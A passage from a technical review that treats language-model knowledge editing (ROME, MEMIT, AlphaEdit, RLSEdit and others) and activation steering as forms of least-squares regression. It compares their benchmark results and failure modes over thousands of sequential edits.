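This is the recursive least squares update with P = C₀⁻¹, so a single MEMIT edit at one layer is exactly the first step of recursive least squares, started from a summary of the layer's usual inputs. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds an editor that continues from there, updating P after every edit. The editor's loss also penalises distance from the original weights, and without that penalty its first step is the same as MEMIT's. Running MEMIT repeatedly differs from recursive least squares if each run starts from the same C₀, because that discards the record of earlier edits.

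ROME's formula lacks the 1 in the denominator. Its write points in the same direction as MEMIT's but removes the whole prediction error, whereas MEMIT removes the fraction s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. Averaged over the sampled keys, s equals the number of entries in a key divided by λ, which for GPT-J is 16,384/15,000, or about 1.1. At this value, MEMIT would correct only about half the error. Rare names should have more unusual keys, and so a larger s and a fuller correction.

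### One objective behind both methods

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli describe ROME and MEMIT as trading off two goals. Preservation means keeping the readouts for old keys unchanged, and memorisation means making new keys return their new values. Both methods minimise the squared error in the old readouts. ROME also requires new keys to return their new values exactly, while MEMIT adds the squared error in the new readouts to the total it minimises.

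ROME and MEMIT had nearly the same overall scores on 1,000 single edits when both were restricted to one layer and ROME's key error was fixed. ROME scored 89.6 and MEMIT 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, and both scored 92.3 on GPT-J. The gap was larger on Llama-2-7B, where ROME's edits carried over to 96.7% of paraphrases and MEMIT's to 91.7%. MEMIT's partial correction may explain this. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues give the same explanation for ROME's advantage on paraphrases in small batches.

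The framework also leads to a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, which fits every new pair exactly:

Δ = R(KᵀC₀⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC₀⁻¹

The matrix KᵀC₀⁻¹K has an inverse only if the new keys are linearly independent, and even then the inverse is often numerically unstable. EMMET therefore adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry of KᵀC₀⁻¹K before inverting. This small repair removes the difference between the methods. With a number α added to the diagonal, the formula equals

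Δ = RKᵀ(αC₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

which is MEMIT with λ multiplied by α. It is no surprise, then, that EMMET performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 edits. In practice, "hard" and "soft" editing of a batch differ by the setting of one number.

### Where the single step stops

The closed-form write stores a value that the editor already has, and regression theory doesn't cover how to find that value. In MEMIT's run of 10,000 edits on GPT-J, finding the target values took 6.5 hours and writing them took 0.9 hours. Each target came from 25 gradient steps through the later layers, on a loss based on the answer's probability rather than squared error. MEMIT also capped each target's distance from the original activation at three quarters of that activation's length.

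MEMIT also departs from a single step by spreading each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a target for the residual stream at layer 8. The write to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap to that target, the write to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so MEMIT runs the model again and recomputes the keys after each write. Each write is an exact regression solution for its own matrix, but the sequence as a whole is not, because attention and nonlinear functions lie between the matrices.

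Spreading an edit over several layers is a separate choice from the regression objective, as Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli point out, and ROME could do it too. They found that a single layer could handle batches of up to 256 edits in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, editing several layers worked better in the two GPT models but not in Llama.

An edit can fail at the search stage even when the write works as intended. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied MEMIT to models that generate text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. Causal tracing identified the same location as in ordinary models, the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits there worked when the new answer was one token long. With longer answers, success fell much more sharply than in comparable ordinary models.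 The search had optimised the target value for the state in which every answer token is blank, but when the model produces a long answer, it passes through states in which some tokens are already filled in. Including such states in the search restored much of the performance without any change to the formula for the write.

### The original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases. They also checked whether the model still gave the old answer for similar subjects for which it was correct. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on these three tests.

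| Model and number of edits | Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one at a time | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | finetuning with capped weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, applied repeatedly | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
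| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Finetuning either failed to change the answers to paraphrases or also changed answers about similar subjects, and ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's generated text more consistent with the new fact than text from the model finetuned with capped changes, but somewhat less fluent, a drawback that these numbers don't reflect. The test is also lenient, since the new answer only has to be more probable than one particular alternative. These were good results for 2022, on models that are now small and old.

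The table also shows that ROME fails when applied thousands of times in a row. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024) found that even 20 successive ROME or MEMIT edits clearly lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on eight general benchmarks, while a single edit barely changed it.

### Does causal tracing find the right layer?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as support for their account of where the model stores facts. They tried editing at different layers and tokens, and the edits carried over to paraphrases best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, about where the causal effects peaked. MEMIT's tests partly support this account, since edits to late MLPs with low causal effects did considerably worse.

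Those comparisons average over many facts, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines facts one by one. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the paper compares the size of the causal tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME worked there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, ROME should work better where the effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

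One reason for caution is that ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But they found much the same when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, where performance was less uniform. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, which closely resembles tracing. Even then, tracing explained at most about 3% more of the variation.

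Tracing helped to identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit, and Hase and colleagues still accept that it shows where information is present as the model runs. They explain the mismatch by proposing that many layers *could* store a fact and only some happen to do so. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all layers, so a strong enough write at one layer can override what others contribute. They note a difficulty with this idea, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily damages a model badly.

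The regression view makes the result less surprising, because a matrix can store any new pair if the key is distinctive enough, whether or not it held the old fact. A successful write shows that the matrix could store the new pair and that later layers used it, which is weak evidence about where the old answer came from. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for edits to activations. In their example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen places changed behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model. Editors can test layers directly, as Park and Jo did after finding that the best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones.

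### Facts that should change along with the edit

If Lionel Messi joins another team, the league he plays in and his country of residence may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. Some edits have many ripple effects. For example, editing a model to place Rome in France should also change which country it places the Colosseum in, and perhaps which language it says people speak in Rome.

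We have no reason to expect a write at one key to make these changes. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Alice's father. The edited model names the new father but still names the old mother, though under the paper's rule the mother should now be the new father's spouse. An edit can also fail when the statement is reversed. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

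*SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits scores for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. After a MEMIT edit, the model correctly answered 19% of questions about logically implied facts, 26% of one type of question that needs two steps of reasoning, and none of the other type. It was also right only 13% of the time when a question used another name for the subject, so weak edits may explain part of the failure. AlphaEdit, a later method that protects old knowledge more strictly, is a cleaner test because it scored 100% on alternative names. It still scored only 21% on implied facts, and 48% and 0% on the two types of two-step question.

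The gap between the two types of two-step question is consistent with the edit being stored under a key. In the first type, the question names the edited subject and asks something about the new answer, such as which country Messi's team plays in. The model produces the edited key and retrieves the new value, and later layers may then use that value to answer the question. This can work well. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model generated text that placed "the stunning Loch Lomond" in the island's surroundings. In the second type, the question describes the subject through someone or something else, so the model may never produce the edited key at the edited layer. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally falls as the number of steps grows.

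Editing one fact can change others, but the changes spread through overlaps in storage rather than logical connections. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit is more likely to affect a second fact when the two facts have similar gradients, meaning that training on either would move the weights in similar directions. Edits can therefore affect logically unrelated facts, or even the negation of the edited statement. For one matrix and one token, a fact's gradient is the outer product of an error signal and a key. The similarity of two such gradients is the similarity of their keys times the similarity of their error signals, so we would expect this finding if ripple effects were a form of interference.

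Better protection of old facts cannot solve this problem, because the implied facts are old facts that should also change. *ChainEdit* first uses logical rules to work out the consequences of an edit, queries the model for any missing facts, such as the new father's spouse, and writes everything as one batch. Changing one fact can therefore require many writes.

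## Ten thousand edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so anyone who updates a model by editing it will have to edit it many times. The edited weight matrix is then much like a DeltaNet memory, because each new pair goes into a matrix that earlier writes have already changed. If the regression view is right, the theory of online regression should predict what goes wrong over many edits and how to prevent it.

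### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME to GPT-J one fact at a time and never edited the same subject twice. Almost every new edit worked until a turning point, which came after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits. Before that point, the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its answers about neighbouring subjects and its scores on four language tasks got worse. Then a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all its earlier edits, fail the language tasks and stop taking new edits. Editing with MEMIT produced the same two phases.

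Gupta and colleagues found that the edits that wreck a model, which they call "disabling edits", changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. The mixed-up keys in ROME's released code could produce changes of that size, so a programming error probably explains part of the sudden phase. The error doesn't explain the gradual phase, or the collapse of MEMIT, whose formula has no denominator that can come close to zero.

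### What a fixed C₀ leaves out

For one new pair with prediction error e, MEMIT changes the readout of any other key q by

e × (kᵀC₀⁻¹q) / (1 + kᵀC₀⁻¹k)

As in ROME, the covariance limits this change on average for ordinary keys. But if every run of MEMIT starts from the same C₀, the formula has no term for the keys of earlier edits. The rarer an edited subject is, the less its key contributes to C₀, so MEMIT barely penalizes changes along the directions that hold edits about obscure subjects.

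Suppose a memory with one output starts at zero, and C₀ is 0.1 times the identity matrix. The first edit has key (1, 0) and target 1, and MEMIT's partial correction brings the readout to 0.91. The second edit has key (0.6, 0.8) and target 0. If C₀ is unchanged, the second write lowers the first key's readout to 0.61. If we add the first key's outer product with itself to C₀ before the second write, the first key's readout falls only to 0.87. The second edit is then slightly less accurate, with a readout of 0.07 instead of 0.05.

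Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured this effect on Llama-3-8B. After 2,000 single edits, an editor that included past keys made the new answer the model's top choice for 95.6% of the facts. Without past keys, it did so for none of them, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 10 instead of 59.8. The added keys also have to come from the subjects already edited. When the experimenters gave MEMIT the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead, the weights grew somewhat more slowly, but editing success fell.

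They also tried storing edits at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", so the edits' keys overlap almost completely. Even with past keys included, only 54.7% of these edits worked after a run of 300, compared with 96.8% for edits stored at the subject's last token. We should expect this of any linear memory, because it cannot return two different values for one key.

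### RLSEdit: adding every edit's keys to the covariance

RLSEdit is the editor that Wang and colleagues built in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*. After t batches of edits, it aims for the matrix W that minimises

(sum of ‖Vᵢ − WKᵢ‖² over all t batches) + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖(W − W₀)K₀‖²

The columns of Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the keys and values of batch i, W₀ is the original matrix, and K₀ holds a sample of ordinary keys. The λ penalty discourages any change to the weights. The μ penalty discourages changes to what ordinary keys return, which is the job C₀ does in MEMIT. (This λ is unrelated to MEMIT's, which sets the weight of C₀.)

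Let S_t be the matrix that collects everything the editor protects:

S_t = λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + K_tK_tᵀ

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an equation for W_tS_t. A new batch adds K_tK_tᵀ to S and V_tK_tᵀ to the other side of the equation, so

W_tS_t = W_{t−1}S_{t−1} + V_tK_tᵀ = W_{t−1}S_t + (V_t − W_{t−1}K_t)K_tᵀ

Multiplying by P_t, the inverse of S_t, gives the update:

W_t = W_{t−1} + (V_t − W_{t−1}K_t)K_tᵀP_t

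The bracketed term is the delta rule's prediction error, computed here for a whole batch. In the paper, C denotes the *inverse* matrix, P_t, although C usually means the covariance itself.

As in the single-pair version of recursive least squares, P_t has its own update, so the editor doesn't need to keep old edits:

P_t = P_{t−1} − P_{t−1}K_t(I + K_tᵀP_{t−1}K_t)⁻¹K_tᵀP_{t−1}

With batches of 100 edits, the only matrix to invert is 100 by 100, however many edits came before. Wang and colleagues measured update times 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter than AlphaEdit's. However, P_t takes a lot of memory, with about 205 million entries for each edited layer of Llama-3-8B. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this memory use in models that also process images by first projecting the keys onto a small, fixed set of directions.

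### AlphaEdit: forbidding some directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty on ordinary readouts with a null-space constraint. It confines the weight change to the null space, the directions at right angles to every key in K₀, which leaves those keys' readouts exactly unchanged. It finds these directions from the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and builds a matrix N that projects onto them. Within this space, it minimises the sum of the error on the new pairs, the squared changes in the readouts of past edits' keys, and the squared size of the weight change.

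For a single new pair and no past edits, the solution is

Δ = e(Nk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀNk)

This is the recursive least squares update with N in place of P. Later steps match too, because the identity that updates P in RLSEdit turns AlphaEdit's formula into recursive least squares started from P = N. AlphaEdit and RLSEdit therefore protect past edits in the same way but protect the original content differently. RLSEdit penalizes changes to a direction more heavily the more ordinary keys use it, while AlphaEdit blocks changes to some directions completely and penalizes changes to all the others equally.

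But ordinary keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction. *BetaEdit* points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so enforcing the constraint strictly would allow no edits. AlphaEdit leaves some directions available for editing by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Every edit then disturbs ordinary readouts slightly, and AlphaEdit no longer has the penalty that would have limited this. Across 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, the total disturbance kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's.

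BetaEdit restores the penalty within the allowed directions. Every 1,000 edits, it also recomputes N to exclude directions that past edits use. LangEdit, the multilingual editor from *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), recomputes its projection at every step.

### Lifelong normalisation

A third approach keeps much simpler statistics. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this approach lifelong normalisation and identify it as the common element in several editors that still work after many edits, including UltraEdit and RLEdit. For each edit, these editors take the key and the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, which serves as the prediction error. They subtract each coordinate's running mean over all edits so far and divide by its running standard deviation.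 UltraEdit then computes the weight change by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the change. RLEdit passes the normalised vectors through an auxiliary network first.

For the keys, this normalisation is a cruder version of ROME's rescaling by C^(−1/2), using statistics from the edits instead of Wikipedia. Performance collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed it.

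Ma and colleagues also ran the second half of a sequence of edits with and without the first half. The later edits worked better when they followed the earlier ones. Ordinary least squares gives no reason to expect this, since every stored pair restricts what later writes can do. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their statistics, which become more accurate as edits accumulate. They prove that, with accurate statistics, successive updates become nearly orthogonal and stay bounded in size. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly, which they could check only indirectly, through their own running estimates.

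### The test on CounterFact

Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and then tested the final model.

| Model | Method | Original prompt (efficacy) | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RLSEdit | 89.94 | 72.84 | 60.56 |
| | AlphaEdit | 66.78 | 58.27 | 51.79 |
| | MEMIT | 49.73 | 49.24 | 51.54 |
| | ROME | 47.57 | 48.45 | 52.52 |
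| | finetuning | 74.76 | 64.49 | 39.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLSEdit | 94.45 | 68.55 | 73.37 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.10 | 70.29 | 75.29 |
| | MEMIT | 53.13 | 51.39 | 51.52 |
| | ROME | 35.70 | 37.16 | 65.20 |
| | finetuning | 65.72 | 56.46 | 45.23 |

An edit counts as a success if the model ranks the new answer above the old one, so a broken model that ranks the two at random scores about 50. On Llama, MEMIT and ROME did no better than chance. ROME's lower score on Qwen may be a milder failure, because the edited Qwen still wrote fluent text and often preferred the old answer. It seems to have lost the edits but kept its general abilities.

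RLSEdit's large lead on Llama disappears on Qwen, where AlphaEdit nearly ties it on efficacy and does slightly better on the other two measures. Even on Llama, RLSEdit considerably harmed the model's answers about similar subjects, on which the unedited model scores about 89. The λ penalty seems to matter little. Qwen did best with λ = 0, and Llama still reached an efficacy of 87.0 without the penalty (in a run with a μ of 12,000, though the paper's list of settings gives 20,000). So most of the benefit must come from protecting ordinary keys and past keys.

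Wang and colleagues also tracked Llama on nine tests of language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. RLSEdit preserved these abilities best. AlphaEdit kept up at first but fell clearly behind after many edits, and the model's abilities declined more with MEMIT, ROME and finetuning. One programming task was to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The model edited with AlphaEdit solved it after 2,000 edits. After 4,000 it used "less than or equal" instead of "less than", after 8,000 it compared numbers with themselves, and after 10,000 it produced almost nothing. The model edited with RLSEdit wrote a correct program at every checkpoint.

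An independent rerun supports the result for AlphaEdit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) measured its efficacy on Llama-3-8B at 99.25 after 2,000 edits and 69.35 after 10,000, close to Wang and colleagues' figure. The model's score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. The model also got much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

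Suresh and Hariharan's results after 5,000 edits are harder to believe. Efficacy was near 50 for all four models they tested, yet GPT-J was back at 97.83 after 10,000. Models damaged this badly don't normally recover, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. *BetaEdit*, by contrast, found that AlphaEdit still made the new answer GPT-J's top choice for 95.9% of facts after 5,000 single edits.

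Making the edits one at a time is harder. In *BetaEdit*'s tests on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with past keys included got 87.1% of CounterFact edits right after 5,000 single edits. After 10,000, it got none right, while BetaEdit still got 73.2%. MEMIT with past keys has the same formula as RLSEdit with λ = 0, which did well in batches of 100, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether a model still works after many edits. The difference could come from the weight on ordinary keys, the batch size, or how the editor obtains its targets.

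### Why early edits did worse

After all 10,000 edits, Wang and colleagues retested the earliest ones. RLSEdit scored 71.22 on the first 500 and 81.28 on the first 4,000. If these scores are comparable with the overall 89.94, edits 501 to 4,000 scored about 83 and the last 6,000 about 96. Other editors did worse on the early edits, but RLSEdit's lower scores there are a problem for the theory, because an exact least-squares solution doesn't depend on the order of the pairs it fits. Both penalties also affect old and new edits equally.

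One likely cause is that the keys change as editing continues. RLSEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of Llama. Keys at layer 4 stay the same because they depend only on unedited weights, but each change at layer 4 alters the keys at layers 5 to 8. By the end of the run, the prompt from an early edit no longer produces quite the same keys under which RLSEdit stored its answer. The keys for recent edits have had less time to change.

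The targets could be another cause. An editor usually searches for the value v on the model as it stands, so an early target suits a model with few edits and a late target suits one with thousands. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how much the choice of model can matter. Let r be the change in the readout that an edit asks for. Existing editors with past keys in the covariance apply r on top of whatever the edited matrix now returns, so r is the whole prediction error. Liu and colleagues instead take keys and requested changes from a saved copy of the original model and aim for W₀k + r. The prediction error is then

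r − (W_{t−1} − W₀)k

The second term is the drift that earlier edits caused at this key, so each write also corrects that drift. With these fixed targets, the update is the same as RLSEdit's with λ = 0, and every step gives the same matrix as one joint MEMIT write of all edits so far.

The difference also affects how far the weights can move. Assume that the keys and requested changes stay bounded and the keys use all directions. With a fixed C₀, every write can be equally large, so the total change may grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. Adding past keys to the covariance makes the inverse shrink like 1/t, so the total change may grow like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is roughly the logarithm of t. With fixed targets, the total change is a sum of t outer products multiplied by an inverse that shrinks like 1/t, so it stays bounded. These are worst cases, but Liu and colleagues observed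 the same ranking in 10,000 single edits. In MEMIT with past keys, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as editing success and language ability dropped.

Fixing the targets may not remove the difference between early and late edits, because keys at later layers can still change when the edited model runs. Scoring early and late edits separately in an editor with fixed targets would help distinguish the effect of changing targets from that of changing keys. Rounding errors, which Liu and colleagues warn can build up in the recursion, could also contribute. Chance could contribute too, if the first 500 facts happened to be hard. Testing those facts immediately after writing them would show whether they were.

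### Is the matrix full?

These editors change a matrix that has one column for each entry of the key, which is 14,336 columns in Llama-3-8B and 18,944 in Qwen2.5-7B. The limit for exact storage is one pair per column. Ten thousand edits use 70% and 53% of that limit, which doesn't leave much room.

AlphaEdit's results after 10,000 edits seem at first to support an explanation based on capacity:

| Model | Width of the edited matrix | Efficacy | Source |
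|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 48.48 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 47.51 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 69.35 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 97.83 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 94.10 | Wang and colleagues |

AlphaEdit failed completely on the two models that received more edits than their matrices have columns, and did well on the two widest. Width may well matter more for AlphaEdit than for other editors, because AlphaEdit confines all edits to a subset of the directions. But the five models also differ in age, training and design, and RLSEdit reached 89.94 on the same Llama model with the same number of edits.

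Writing the edits jointly tests more directly whether the matrix has run out of room. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, while writing 10,000 edits jointly still worked. So a matrix that stores all 10,000 edits exists, but the sequential editors didn't reach it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that ROME fails even earlier, keeping fewer than 90% of its edits on Llama-2-7B after about 15, far too few to fill a matrix with thousands of columns. Poorly protected keys explain these early failures much better than a lack of room.

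*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) suggests why general abilities fail along with the edits. It breaks Llama-3-8B's weight matrices into their singular directions, which are separate input-output channels. General abilities depend mostly on the strongest channels, which accumulated edits gradually corrupt.

Some crowding remains even with good protection. With fixed targets on Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that success fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same range, success on paraphrases fell from 54.4% to 49.0% and MMLU from 72.5 to 70.5. Ordinary keys already used every direction before the first edit, leaving no free space in the matrix, so each write slightly reduces accuracy elsewhere.

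The number of edits that fit then depends on how much error the model can tolerate. The capacity theorems for random keys allow a matrix to store far more key-value pairs than it has columns if the right answer only has to score highest. Ma and colleagues ran UltraEdit and RLEdit for 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, whose edited matrices have 14,336 columns, and both editors still worked as long as they kept the normalisation. The edits change several layers, which adds capacity, but no single one of those matrices could have stored 20,000 arbitrary values exactly.

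## Adding a steering vector

The edits in the last two sections changed weight matrices, where it was clear what the memory was. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and leaves the weights unchanged. Regression is still involved, but in making the vector rather than adding it.

### How to make one

Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". A single pair of texts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the intended behaviour, so later methods average over many pairs. In contrastive activation addition, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, each pair has one text that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The method records the activation at the last token of each text at one layer and averages the differences:

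v = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ)

where bᵢ is the activation with the behaviour and aᵢ the one without. While the model generates text, the method adds αv to the activation at every token position, where α is the chosen strength.

The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the texts don't have to come in pairs. This general version is called difference-in-means. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, takes one average over texts that express a concept and the other over ordinary answers to unrelated instructions. It tries 14 strengths for each concept and keeps the one whose outputs score best.

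### The mean difference as a regression

Suppose we want a single vector s that brings each aᵢ close to bᵢ when we add it. The squared error is

½ × average of ‖bᵢ − aᵢ − s‖²

and its gradient with respect to s is s − v. At s = 0 the gradient is −v, so one gradient step of size one lands on v, where the gradient is zero. The mean difference is therefore the least-squares fit among all constant shifts, and a single step from zero reaches it. The targets bᵢ come from running the model on real texts, so they exist before the edit does, as a meaningful regression claim requires.

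If every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly, as *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out. Some other methods often don't recover it. Principal component analysis, for example, picks the direction in which the differences vary most, which need not be the direction they share.

*Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the same vector from a different least-squares problem. It looks for the affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that changes the activations of one class as little as possible while giving them the same mean as the other class. The best function adds v to every activation, because the changes must average to v, and their mean squared length is never less than the squared length of their average. The two are equal only if all the changes are the same. ROME also makes the least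 disturbing change that satisfies a constraint.

Even the best constant shift can be a poor fit. Adding v removes this fraction of the squared error:

‖v‖² / (average of ‖bᵢ − aᵢ‖²)

When a behaviour's individual differences point in different directions, they cancel in the average, and the best constant shift removes only a small fraction of the squared error. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that such behaviours are hard to steer. Individual differences had similar lengths across the paper's datasets, but the length of their mean varied widely. In the datasets that steered worst, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as their mean, so the best constant shift removed less than a sixteenth of the squared error. Here the regression view does help predict the model's behaviour, since steering works badly where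 a constant shift fits badly.

### Adding the vector is an additive write

Once v exists, no further fitting takes place. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, describe the addition as gradient ascent on a score. If the score of an activation h is the dot product vᵀh, its gradient with respect to h is v, and a step of size α gives h + αv. The same result is the exact solution of a trade-off, because h + αv is the vector x that maximises

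vᵀx − ‖x − h‖² / (2α)

This objective resembles the trade-off between stability and plasticity that defines a regression step, but its term for the new content is linear instead of squared. The linear term has no target, so the score keeps growing as x moves further along v. The loss behind linear attention, −vᵀWk, has the same defect. Steering is therefore an additive write that adds the same vector regardless of what the stream already contains.

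For example, let v = (1, 0) and α = 3. Steering moves the activation (0, 1) to (3, 1) and the activation (5, 1) to (8, 1), even though the second already had plenty of the content that v adds. An edit that set the first coordinate to 5, which is the kind LoReFT makes, would add 5 to the first activation's coordinate and nothing to the second's. Steering twice with the same vector also doubles the shift, whereas repeating a full delta-rule write has no further effect.

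The two regression readings apply to different stages. Making the steering vector v solves a regression problem exactly, and the solution is to add v at strength one. Adding it at another strength α leaves an extra squared error of (1 − α)²‖v‖². At α = 2, this extra error is as large as with no steering. Developers nevertheless choose α by looking at the model's outputs, and the best value can be far from one.

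### A memory with one key

A constant shift can be written as a linear memory if every input gets the same key, the number 1. The memory matrix then has a single column, s, and every input reads out s. Recursive least squares on this memory gives

s ← s + (d − s)/t

when the t-th difference d arrives, which is just a running average. Difference-in-means is what recursive least squares would store in a memory that can't tell its inputs apart.

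The overlap between any two keys is 1, so interference is complete and the memory returns the same value for every input. It can hold one value exactly, and adding a second makes it return the sum of the two. ROME's edit to the Space Needle mostly spares other subjects because their keys differ, but a steering vector changes the activations by the same amount for a question about arithmetic as for one about love. Any selectivity has to come from the later layers, or from someone switching the vector on and off. Making the edit depend on the activation, or converting it into a change to a weight matrix, would give different inputs different keys.

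An instruction in a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, unlike a constant shift. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found this in *Steer Like the LLM* by running models on the same response with and without an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracting the activations. They then trained several replacements for the instruction and tested them on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score at a strength where the text's coherence was 80 out of 100.

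| Edit at one layer | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference-in-means | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| constant vector, fitted to the prompted activations | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| same fit, with a strength that depends on the token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

Letting the strength vary helped in all three models, but in the two Llama models most of the gain came from first fitting a better constant vector. That fit also minimised a squared error, with the prompted activations for the same text as its targets, at the edited layer and every later one. Difference-in-means ignores later layers. So the choice of regression problem can matter more than whether the edit is constant.

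### What happens as the strength grows

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues treat steering, LoRA and direct finetuning of a weight matrix as cases of one affine change, in which steering alters only the bias. They tested all three at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on a psychopathy questionnaire, open-ended questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AXBENCH. They trained each with two objectives and also tested an untrained difference-in-means vector.

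Preference is the log-ratio of the probabilities of two reference answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. Utility is the log-odds of the sum of these probabilities, and is meant to measure whether the model can still produce a sensible answer of either kind. It is an imperfect measure because a good answer in different words counts against it.

As the strength m grows, preference rises linearly, then bends and levels off. Utility falls and eventually levels off too. A linear memory predicts only the linear stage, since adding mv to h changes any linear readout ωᵀh by mωᵀv. Even that stage is weak evidence for the memory view, because any smooth function responds linearly to a small enough change.

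To explain the levelling off, Xu and colleagues assume that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation away from the region they handle well. They express reliability as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the region, and L and p set how quickly reliability falls. Positive and negative strengths each have their own values. Preference is then (γm + β)D(m) + c, a linear response weakened by unreliability, and utility is a multiple of D(m) plus a constant.

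These curves fit well, with the share of variance explained (R²) above 0.95 in most cases and a low of 0.83 for one of the LoRA edits. But the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, and none of them comes from measuring how far activations are from the region. Under the formula, preference settles at a new level only if p is exactly one half. If p is larger, preference eventually falls back to c, and if p is smaller, it keeps growing.

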